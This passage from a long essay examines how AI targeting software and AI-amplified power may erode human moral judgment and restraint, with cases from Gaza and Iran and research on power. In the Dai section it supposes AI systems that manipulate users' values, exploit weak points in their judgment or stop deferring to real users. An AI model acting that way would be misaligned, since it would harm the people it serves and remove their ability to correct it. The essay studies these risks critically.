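4. Good character depends on moral skill, so people's character suffers too.

Of the claims discussed here, only the claim that abilities weaken without practice has been tested much in experiments, and those involved fractions, reading and detecting polyps. The results for polyps are mixed. No experiment described so far has measured whether people's moral judgment gets worse after they leave it to AI for months.

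Whether AI takes away people's practice in making moral decisions depends on how they use it. An officer with targeting software may approve more strikes in a day than she used to consider in a week, so in one sense she makes more moral decisions. But she learns little from approving a recommendation she has barely thought about. She also gets less feedback than a doctor, who can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma.

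Spotting polyps resembles one part of moral judgment, noticing what is at stake. An officer has to see the child's bicycle outside a house before she can worry about the child. If months of using software can make a doctor search less carefully, they could plausibly do the same to an officer. We can learn much less from the colonoscopy studies about how people weigh a child's life against a military gain, because no lab test exists for the right answer. Nor can we learn from them whether an officer would have the courage to refuse a commander.

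People also practise moral judgment outside work. A doctor does colonoscopies only at the clinic, but an officer has to be fair to her children and honest with her friends whatever software she uses. That practice should help protect her conscience in general, but it would do less for her ability to recognise a funeral in grainy drone footage, which she can practise hardly anywhere outside work.

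Vallor argues that technology could also build moral skill, although market and cultural forces currently do little to encourage this. A simulator could give an officer a year's worth of hard cases in a week and show her the consequences of each choice. A chatbot might prompt her to give reasons, as one did in the student discussions about a self-driving car. Skill reallocation could help too. If software finds the vehicles, the officer has more time to think about who lives nearby, provided her commander doesn't use that time to assign her more targets.

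### Caring without being able to act

Suppose 50 of the strikes proposed to the officer would hit a target beside an occupied house, and she would refuse any of them if she noticed the house. She used to miss five of the houses. After a year with software that doesn't mark houses, she misses 20. She therefore approves four times as many strikes that she would herself condemn, even though she still gives harm the same weight, *H*, in the model of approval.

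An officer whose judgment has weakened but whose values haven't changed will refuse a strike if someone points out a house she missed, and she will probably be horrified that she nearly approved it. An officer whose values have drifted will approve the strike even after seeing the house.

A trial could look for both changes. Researchers could train two groups of officers for six months, one with software that marks houses, vehicles and people and one without it. They would then test everyone on unmarked footage, and later on written descriptions that mention every house. If the officers who had used the software did worse only on the footage, they would have lost some of their ability to notice what matters. If they also judged the written cases differently, the pattern of their answers would suggest why. Officers who had become worse at weighing harm would probably be inconsistent, wrongly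 approving some strikes and wrongly refusing others, while officers who cared less would consistently approve more strikes.

Dependence can also trap an officer who sees a problem with the software. She may decide that it gives too little weight to harm to civilians and want to stop using it, but if she can no longer do the job without it, or believes she can't, she may keep using it anyway. Practice without the software might restore her ability to act on her objection, but it would do little for an officer who no longer objects.

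## Do faster and larger operations weaken restraint?

An army can do far more harm even if its officers stay as skilled and humane as before. If software finds more targets and the officers approve them by the same standard as before, the number of strikes rises.

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that software, by supplying targets quickly and in large numbers, threatens what they call the principle of restraint, the habit of stopping short of the legal limit. The law of war forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians. It permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, so an army that could lawfully bomb every enemy truck may leave most of them alone. Commanders have had moral and practical reasons to hold back, and often they couldn't attack every target. Shereshevsky considers the weakening of this restraint a more profound risk than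 deference to software.

Only part of this was moral restraint, because an army that can't find a target isn't choosing to spare it. People who live near the target are as safe as they would be if the army were holding back, but only until someone gives it the means to find the target.

### What scarcity used to prevent

In Shereshevsky's example, a traditional targeting process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. He assumes that the targets are lawful, so the argument doesn't depend on mistakes. The law permits some harm to bystanders if it isn't excessive compared with the military gain. If an average of one bystander dies for every two strikes, deaths rise from 50 a year to more than 9,000, and all of them could be lawful.

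Mistakes would add to this. The table assumes that the army attacks every target on its list.

| | 100 targets a year | 50 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in a year | 100 | 18,250 |
| Wrongful strikes if 5% are mistakes | 5 | about 900 |
| Wrongful strikes if 1% are mistakes | 1 | about 180 |
| Error rate that keeps wrongful strikes at five | 5% | about 0.03% |

Reluctance to trust software, like that of the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment, would offset little of the increase. If officers approved 60% of the 100 targets from analysts but only 30% of the 18,250 from software, strikes would still rise from 60 a year to about 5,500.

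When AI makes target lists longer, it may also make them less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old, and a wrong label leads to a wrongful strike only if people fail to catch it.

Mistakes could also become more common because the officer no longer has to choose among targets. When strikes are scarce, each one uses up a chance to hit another target, and that loss is part of *c*, the cost of acting in the first section's model of approval. Suppose she can order two strikes a week and always has at least two targets she is 99% sure of. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 20, each is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 to her. A target she is 97% sure of is worth only 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37, so she passes it over.

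If she then gets the software and weapons to strike everything on the list, *c* falls to zero and her threshold drops from 99% to 95.2%. She now approves the target she used to pass over, and up to 4.8% of the strikes she adds may hit the wrong people. She still gives harm the same weight, but scarcity had made her stricter than her values required.

### Gaza

The Israeli military used two well-known AI systems in its war in Gaza. Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phone numbers.

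*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024, The Washington Post) reported that Israel's bank of prepared targets ran low after the first bombardment. According to two people familiar with the operation, Gospel refilled it, and the campaign continued without interruption. This closely fits Shereshevsky and Shany's argument, since an army that depended on analysts might have had to slow down.

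Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that before Gospel, analysts could produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine generated 100 a day. That is about 730 times as many, an even larger increase than in Shereshevsky's illustration. But Kohavi was praising a system he had championed, and a suggested target does not always lead to a strike. The military did say in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

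Accounts differ on how carefully people checked Lavender's output. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, in a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues, citing Dwoskin's investigation for the Post, think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. But one of them said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.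 The Post's account therefore contradicts the claim that checks usually took 20 seconds, but it supports +972's claim that they were sometimes minimal.

It also supports Kahn and colleagues' emphasis on commanders. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the military reduced this to one when the war began. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, said that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the military accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war.

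The software may have made those limits matter more, though it didn't set them. A rule that accepts 15 deaths for a low-level militant can do far more damage when a system lists thousands of such people than when analysts can locate only a few. Some of the Post's sources argued that automation enabled the change in norms for this reason. The Israeli military says that its assessments follow the law and that its tools have reduced harm to bystanders.

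### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Maven system supported almost all of the US strikes. Klare reports that after an attack, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

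It is less clear how many of the strikes Maven made possible. CSIS describes the first day's total, more than 1,000 targets, as ten times what US forces could have managed before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the admiral in charge described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, US forces could already strike about 500 a day before Maven, given enough planners and time to prepare.

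In the army exercises described in the first section, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. A commander who kept all 2,000 could in principle run 100 such cells, or could run one and have everyone else check its work. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

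On the first day of the Iran war, at least one US missile struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

AI's role in the strike remains unsettled. Central Command, which runs the war, declined to comment on it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. But according to Klare, the preliminary assessment found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor's *How Trump's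 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) refers to media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when he wrote in late November.

These explanations are compatible. People may have failed to update the record, and software may then have copied the old label onto a list before anyone rechecked it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Wrongful strikes could then increase even if the software never misidentified anything.

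An earlier US airstrike, in Iraq in 2024, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that he was the first publicly identified victim of a strike in which officials admitted using AI to help with targeting. Their admission doesn't show that the AI caused his death, since the same people might have ordered the strike without it.

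### How pace could change norms

The officer's standards have stayed fixed so far, but a fast campaign might change them or make them irrelevant. A commander who measures success by the number of targets struck gives her a reason to approve more. Both militaries publicised their totals, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

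A formal quota would have a stronger effect. If the officer must approve 40 of the 50 targets on the day's list, she can choose which ten to drop, but she has to approve the fortieth-best however much or little she cares about harm. The published totals don't show that any officer had a quota or approved a strike to raise the count.

There is better evidence that each target now gets less human time. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, they spend a hundredth of the hours on each target. But Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that 97% of the time used to go on collecting data and about 3% on analysing it. By his figures, a target that once took 100 hours got about three hours of analysis. The 20-person cell has one hour in total, so even if software now does all the collecting, analysis time has fallen by at least two-thirds.

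This is a rough estimate that combines an exercise with an offhand remark, and it does not measure how well people used the three hours. It is also uncertain whether less time produces worse approvals, since the aircraft experiment could not isolate the effect of time pressure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that people under time pressure find it difficult to verify recommendations independently. The warning is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

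Past approvals can also become the standard for later ones. Suppose the officer approves a strike beside an occupied house because the target is exceptionally important. The next time, she compares the case with that approval instead of her original rule, and a somewhat less important target seems acceptable. A person familiar with Israel's procedures described something similar to the Post. The person said that at the beginning of the war the military halved the intelligence work it did after Lavender flagged someone, "which is okay, because it's war", and that later it sometimes skipped this work entirely.

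If standards shift a little with each case rather than with time, a faster pace would speed up this kind of drift. An officer with 50 targets a day sees as many in a year as the old process produced in more than 180 years. Of the changes described here, this one is the closest to value drift and has the weakest evidence. A single anonymous account of an institution cutting its checks can't show that the people doing the checking came to care less. The higher limits on civilian deaths don't show gradual drift either, because a commander can raise a limit with one order.

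An organisation can also lose the people who would have objected. According to the Post, leaders of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI. Two former senior military leaders said the emphasis on technology eroded a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could take concerns straight to top commanders. As with the drone squadrons, the group may become less restrained even though no individual in it does.

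### Hostility, policy and better aim

Hostility and policy could explain much of the destruction even without the software. After the 7 October 2023 attack, Israel's leaders might have accepted more civilian deaths whatever tools they had. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would do much less damage without these systems, or would attack as widely as human capacity allowed.

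US policy also changed before and during the Iran war. According to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. If fewer people are looking for mistakes like the one at Minab, they become more likely whether or not the military uses Maven.

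The search for targets wasn't always what limited armies in the past, either. By July 2026 the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. O'Connor compares this with remarks by Curtis LeMay, an Air Force general, about Korea and by Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, about Afghanistan. If those wars also ran short of targets, limited capacity can't have kept American forces far below the legal limit in every case.

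Better identification might also spare people whom a less informed army would have killed. Shereshevsky accepts that AI could help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Suppose software cuts an army's rate of mistaken strikes from 5% to 2%. If the army makes 1,000 strikes, the number of mistaken ones falls from 50 to 20. But if it uses the software to make more than 2,500 strikes, the number rises above 50. So the dispute is partly over whether strikes made with software replace ones that would have happened anyway or add to them.

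The gain also depends on which checks the software replaces. One Israeli soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how many people were left in about 50 buildings by counting mobile phones near a tower. A building showed green, meaning it was ready to go to a commander, if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less. The method missed people whose phones were switched off and children without phones. He said that without AI, the military might have called people to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

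Supporters of the technology also argue that faster targeting saves lives by shortening wars. The Iran war was still going on nearly nine months after the first day's 1,000 strikes, so speed did not guarantee a short war, though the war might have lasted longer without those strikes.

### A comparison that could separate them

The best study would compare similar units in the same war, under the same rules and facing the same enemy, some of which received the software months before the others. If only the early units began to strike more often, hostility and policy would be unlikely to explain the difference. Investigators would need to record mistakes and civilian deaths both per strike and in total, since the rate could fall while the total rose.

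A second comparison would keep the software the same while commanders tighten or loosen the rules. Both comparisons are necessary because the effects of the software and the rules may multiply. The invented numbers below show strikes per month by four comparable units.

| | Strict rules | Permissive rules |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting software | 10 | 40 |
| Targeting software | 20 | 400 |

In this hypothetical case, the software adds 10 strikes a month under strict rules and 360 under permissive ones. Loosening the rules adds 30 without the software and 380 with it. If real figures looked like this, neither AI nor policy alone would explain the increase. Shereshevsky's concern would then be justified chiefly in wars where hostility has already weakened other restraints.

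Such comparisons are difficult in real wars. Armies tend to send new tools to the busiest units first, which would make the tools look more destructive than they are. The records may also be inadequate. Reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from people, and a former official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew. Lewis also argues that an army that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

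A war game would avoid some of these problems and could also test for value drift. Researchers would randomly assign each officer strict or permissive orders and a list that supplied five or fifty targets an hour. Afterwards, every officer would judge the same written cases, with no time limit, software or count of approvals. If the officers given the faster list approved more of these cases, the pace would have changed their standards, at least for a while. If the groups judged alike, the faster list would have produced more strikes without changing what officers considered acceptable.

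## Does control of powerful AI corrupt those who hold it?

An officer who approves targets follows rules that other people wrote. Those people, and the executives who run AI companies, can now direct software that does the work of a large staff. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt could apply to them in two ways. Power may change what they care about, or it may remove the obstacles that used to restrain them. Psychologists have studied the first possibility for more than fifty years, but they have nearly always studied power over people, not machines.

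### Power over workers' pay

In a 1972 experiment by the psychologist David Kipnis, 28 business students supervised workers from a distance in a simulated job. Half of the students could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, while the other half could only use persuasion. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, reports that the supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and those among them who had made the most attempts to influence workers gave the lowest ratings. Of the supervisors with powers, 35% wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of those without.

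In groups of 14, that is about six people. The low ratings may also have come from a reasonable inference. Supervisors who had offered a raise couldn't tell whether the worker was diligent or just wanted the money, and supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to credit the worker's own motivation. If so, power changed what supervisors believed about their workers. That could make it easier to treat workers badly, but it isn't value drift. An executive whose staff is mostly software has fewer people to misjudge in this way.

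MacLellan found no published replication of Kipnis's study in the four decades since, even after writing to experts in the field. His own pilot recorded only 28 attempts at influence, and participants almost never used power, whether or not he had given them any. The pilot is too little evidence to overturn Kipnis's result, but Kipnis's study was also small.

Power can also make people more attentive. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, had participants exchange emails as professors, who made the decisions, or as students, who depended on them. The professors judged individual students more accurately than the students judged them. Their judgment got worse when their task focused their responsibility on the organisation instead of the people in it. By that logic, a commander who has to report how many targets her unit struck will notice less about the people nearby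 than one who has to report on their safety.

### Taking money from followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), gave students power over real money. In the first of two experiments, 162 of them acted as leaders. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more points and reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more points and reduced their followers' total by 180.

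Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share who took a selfish option. The earlier team's figures are estimates from a fitted model.

| Leader's situation | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
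| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Only the fourth option led leaders to choose more selfishly in both experiments, and it could have done so without changing the leaders themselves. It offered three times the gain, so it would have tempted some people who had turned down the smaller one. It also made two of the four options selfish, instead of one of three, so even leaders who chose at random would have looked more corrupt. The effect of having more followers, which Giurge and colleagues did not reproduce, can also be explained without corruption. Three followers shared the loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, and a leader could take the money while doing less harm to any one person.

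Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment followed leaders through 15 decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% endorsed the selfish option. Low-power leaders then had one follower and three options throughout, while high-power leaders gained two more followers after the fifth decision and a fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had earlier rejected the selfish option, 47% of those with low power never chose a selfish option in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with high power.

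Power led many people to break a rule they had just endorsed. For leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly five times out of five was 20% at first, 25% once they had more followers, and 39% once they had the fourth option. Most of the increase came with the fourth option, which made selfishness pay better. These leaders may have believed in the rule as much as before but been unwilling to give up that much money to follow it.

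Giurge and colleagues came closer to testing for inner change. After leaders learned their role, but before they divided the money, they considered three unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. They ranked the considerations that mattered to them, and the researchers scored how much importance the leaders gave to principles such as justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored an estimated 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, about half a standard deviation.

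This resembles the carry-over test, because the dilemmas had nothing to do with followers' pay. But leaders with three followers divided the money no more selfishly than leaders with one, and moral reasoning was linked to selfish choices in only some of the statistical models. It would also be surprising if learning that they would decide for three people instead of one changed how leaders think about a dying patient. Other researchers would need to repeat the result, and test people again weeks later, before it could count as evidence of value drift.

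### Feeling powerful

A sense of power may also make people bolder. Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky (2006) found that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and that this optimism accounted for their riskier choices (cited in Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021, *The problem of demand effects in power studies*). That would mean they judged the odds differently but had no greater appetite for risk. The effect was weaker when powerful people also felt responsible.

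Many experiments on power ask people to remember controlling someone or to imagine being a boss, instead of giving them actual power. Participants can then guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Khademi and colleagues tested this with 1,632 people online. Some did the memory exercise, while others decided how to share lottery tickets among five people. Power slightly raised the risks people said they would take, but it had no significant effect in either of two tasks where their choices had real consequences.

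In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, standard exercises did not even make people feel more powerful. In *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the memory exercise by showing that its effects shrink or reverse depending on how easily people can think of an example. Someone who struggles to remember being in charge may well feel less powerful afterward. This could explain some failed replications, but it also makes the exercise an unreliable way to learn about people who have real power.

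The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, gives more support to the idea that power changes behaviour. It combined 813 samples totalling nearly 270,000 participants. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less inhibited behaviour, and emotion explained more of the effect on behaviour than thinking did. Combining many studies reduces random error but doesn't remove errors that many of them share, such as those caused by participants guessing the hypothesis.

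People who act with less inhibition do not necessarily behave worse. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on helping others. Zhang and Wei (2023) did find an association between power and unethical behaviour across 132 samples, but status, meaning respect from others, was associated with less unethical behaviour. Leaders often have both power and status, and the two effects may partly offset each other. Someone who gains abilities from AI could have power without having earned anyone's respect.

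### Does power change people or free them to be themselves?

In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies people already have. The best evidence for this comes from *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), in which DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. When they felt powerful, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly and became more alert to moral issues, while people with a weak moral identity became more selfish and less alert. On this account, AI gives an executive more ways to act on her values without changing them.

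In Bendahan and colleagues' game, by contrast, leaders who scored high on honesty were less selfish at first, but power's effect on them was not detectably weaker than its effect on other leaders. This result may differ from the one for moral identity because the two traits are different, or because feeling powerful is different from having a larger payoff.

Mead and colleagues (2018) tested whether power makes people more narcissistic, which sounds like a more lasting change. Participants with high testosterone who became bosses were more likely to insist on respect and to approve of sometimes taking credit for a subordinate's idea. About 85% of the sample had low or average testosterone and showed no such change, according to PsyPost (2018). Mead added that the people power affects worst also want it most and are most likely to get it. If she is right, powerful people could be unusually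 selfish even if power had changed few of them.

A London School of Economics blog describes a field experiment in which 108 managers, on five of ten workdays, did an exercise intended to make them feel powerful. The researchers compared how the managers treated others on those days and on the other five, and report results largely in line with Acton's remark. A lasting change would affect both kinds of day, so this design would mostly miss it, as would the trial with a single bail judge.

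### Values in unfamiliar territory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives a reason to worry about AI in particular. A machine-learning system can do well on cases like those it learned from but fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Dai thinks human values probably have the same weakness, because people's moral reactions formed in a narrow range of situations. Someone who behaves sensibly in those situations might behave almost at random outside them.

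An AI could distort its user's values or judgment even if it did just what she wanted. It might give her power faster than her moral development could keep up, or offer her something far more addictive than today's video games. By trying to find out what she likes best, it could in effect search for weak points in her judgment. If she asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. The user and the AI together could therefore be unsafe even if the AI were faithful to her.

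One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether she may switch the game off, whether saving it first makes a difference, and whether saving it still helps if she never plans to restart it. Her instincts give little guidance. She can't assume that leaving it on is the safe choice, because that might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

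A powerful person is also worth manipulating. Dai points out that an AI designed to change someone's values can easily measure its success by checking whether the person has accepted the new ones. An AI designed to protect that person has a harder task, because it must distinguish manipulation from useful information.

Readers, including other AI safety researchers, raised several objections in online discussions. One was that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are in unfamiliar situations, and that human reasoning has already coped with a world very different from our ancestors'. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness in others.

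Another reader asked what it could mean for someone's values to be wrong. Software that labels a dog as a cat is wrong because there is a right answer, but there may be no outside standard for a person's values. And someone facing an alien choice might be indifferent. Dai had no formal answer, but he said a value produced by random extrapolation seems as arbitrary as one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He added that philosophical reasoning might help people decide which extensions of their values make sense.

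The dispute over whether morality is objective matters less for moral restraint. Suppose an executive comes to enjoy dominating people. By her new standards, nothing has gone wrong. But the people she dominates still need to know whether she will refrain from harming them, and they can ask that without settling the dispute.

Another objection was that an AI that shared its user's values would share her wish not to become corrupt. Dai replied that many users won't have thought about the danger. Even a careful AI may face choices it can't settle without asking her, and it may be unable to ask without influencing her answer. Others accepted the problem but thought it less urgent, since researchers might be able to address it later if safety improves as fast as capability.

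The argument rests on an analogy, and Dai has called for evidence of how big the problem is. The experiments on power provide little, because people have had authority over one another throughout history, so a student put in charge of three others is in a familiar situation. A better test would compare moral judgments about familiar and unfamiliar cases. If Dai is right, people's answers about conscious software, or about commanding a million AI workers, should depend more on how the question is worded and vary more from month to month than their answers about familiar cases. Such instability would support his premise, but it wouldn't show that AI had corrupted anyone.

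### When nobody has to agree

A leader may also behave worse with AI even if her values haven't changed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that leaders have needed other people to carry out their plans, and that those people could refuse. A leader who can use AI to do the work no longer needs their cooperation.

Suppose a seriously illegal plan needs ten people, each of whom has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If software that always obeys replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%, even though the leader's intentions haven't changed.

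In practice, people's refusals aren't independent, because one person's objection can encourage others. A single leak may also stop a plan that everyone else has joined. If all eight software replacements are copies of one model, they will probably all obey or all refuse. The dice experiments give some reason to expect obedience, since GPT-4 carried out requests for full cheating far more often than people did.

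But how obedient AI systems are depends on how companies design them. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, suggested designing AI systems to help maintain a balance of power. They would follow the law and company rules instead of simply obeying a chief executive or president, and they would report suspicious activity to several people in authority.

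When AI replaces staff who might object to a leader's orders, the loss of that restraint could eventually change how she thinks. A leader who expects objections has to consider how an order will look to the people who must carry it out. After years without objections, she may stop considering it. Her behaviour alone wouldn't reveal this, because if human staff took the work back, she might give milder orders at once in expectation of refusals, whether or not her values had changed. Researchers would learn more by asking her privately, before she has the AI and again after years of using it, which orders she would give if nobody could refuse.

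### Who holds such power now?

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that some people at both companies already have access to internal models far more powerful than the public ones. More than two dozen sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely.

The report is evidence about the models and what employees fear, but it gives no reason to think that anyone's values at either company have changed. If anything, the employees' willingness to object suggests that the human check Davidson and his co-authors worry about losing still exists there, at least partly. And if the models are hard to control, the companies have less power than the models' abilities would suggest.

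Anyone who predicts that such access will corrupt people must assume that directing AI affects a person much as directing people does. None of the experiments on power tested this assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes the antisocial effects of high positions to power over others. A programmer with a hundred AI agents may mainly gain control over her own work. An executive whose agents decide who gets a loan has power over people, but she may never meet them or think of them as subordinates.

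The prediction also depends on effects seen in a single session lasting for years, and growing as a leader's reach expands from three people to millions. Nobody has tested either assumption directly, or measured leaders' values before and after AI replaced their staff.

A modified money game could test the first assumption. For a month, each participant would earn points by directing a team of people or AI agents, or by working alone. Everyone would then divide money with strangers, choosing from the same options, with the same possible gain for themselves and the same cost to each stranger. If those who had directed AI took more than the others, greater temptation couldn't explain the difference.

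### Could AI make its holders more careful?

AI might also improve the judgment of the people who direct it. Dai himself thinks AI may be a huge opportunity to correct human weaknesses, for example by helping people reflect on moral and philosophical questions. An AI adviser could remind an executive that she condemned a similar plan last year, find an error in her estimate of who would suffer, or describe the plan from those people's point of view. It could also refuse to help with an abuse of power, as some human subordinates would.

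There is only indirect evidence that this would work. The supportive chatbot in the self-driving car discussions improved students' reasoning without clearly affecting their decisions, and those students had no power over anyone. Khademi and colleagues cite research in which powerful people tended to ignore advice, so the people with the most influence may benefit least. Sabey's finding about emotion also suggests that an executive elated by a run of successes may need something other than a better argument.

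A person who controls a powerful AI can also choose which AI advises her. If she prefers one that flatters her, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did, she may become more certain without her judgment improving. If she runs the company that trains the AI, she may be able to replace a version that refuses her requests.

Dai has suggested a more radical safeguard, an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people it imagines in a safe and familiar setting. The AI would learn from its real users what the idealised people want, but it could stop relying on those users if they became corrupt. One researcher objected that real people in a situation often deserve more trust than idealised people reasoning about it from afar. The safeguard would also be dangerous if the AI misjudged what the idealised people wanted, because its users might then be unable to correct it.

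More modest AI advisers would be easier to test, and the ten-day experiment shows that managers will take part in such a trial at work. On randomly chosen days, before a manager announced a decision, an AI could ask her how it would affect each member of her team. The team would rate how fairly she treated them without knowing which days she had used the AI, and would rate her again once she no longer had it.

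## Which working procedures keep an operator's judgment independent?

An AI changes a manager's routine when it asks how her decision will affect each member of her team. Employers can also change what an operator sees first, what she has to write down and what she hears afterwards. The right change depends on the cause of the problem. Reminding an officer that she is responsible for a strike won't help if she has forgotten how to recognise a house, and practice at recognising houses won't help if she sees the house but trusts the software anyway.

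Even automation bias may need more than one remedy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow a machine without checking contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and still follow the machine. Making the officer look at the footage can correct the weak form but not the strong form, in which she has already seen it.

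### Deciding before the software does

An employer can make the officer record her own judgment before she sees the software's, make her wait, or hide the recommendation until she asks for it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of quickly accepting what the software recommends. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

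In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

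| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, though they still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Across all meals, it made no real difference. Going by the averages, people found the ingredient slightly less often with forcing when the AI was right (about 67% of the time instead of 72%), but a gap that small could be chance.

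Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong and how much a mistake matters. Suppose the same rates applied to an officer whose software gets 20 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. Forcing would prevent about 3.2 wrongful strikes and lose about 49 legitimate targets. If a wrongful strike does 20 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, as in the first section's model, forcing would avoid 64 units of harm and lose 49 units of benefit. If the software got only ten wrong, forcing would avoid only 32 units of harm and would do more harm than good.

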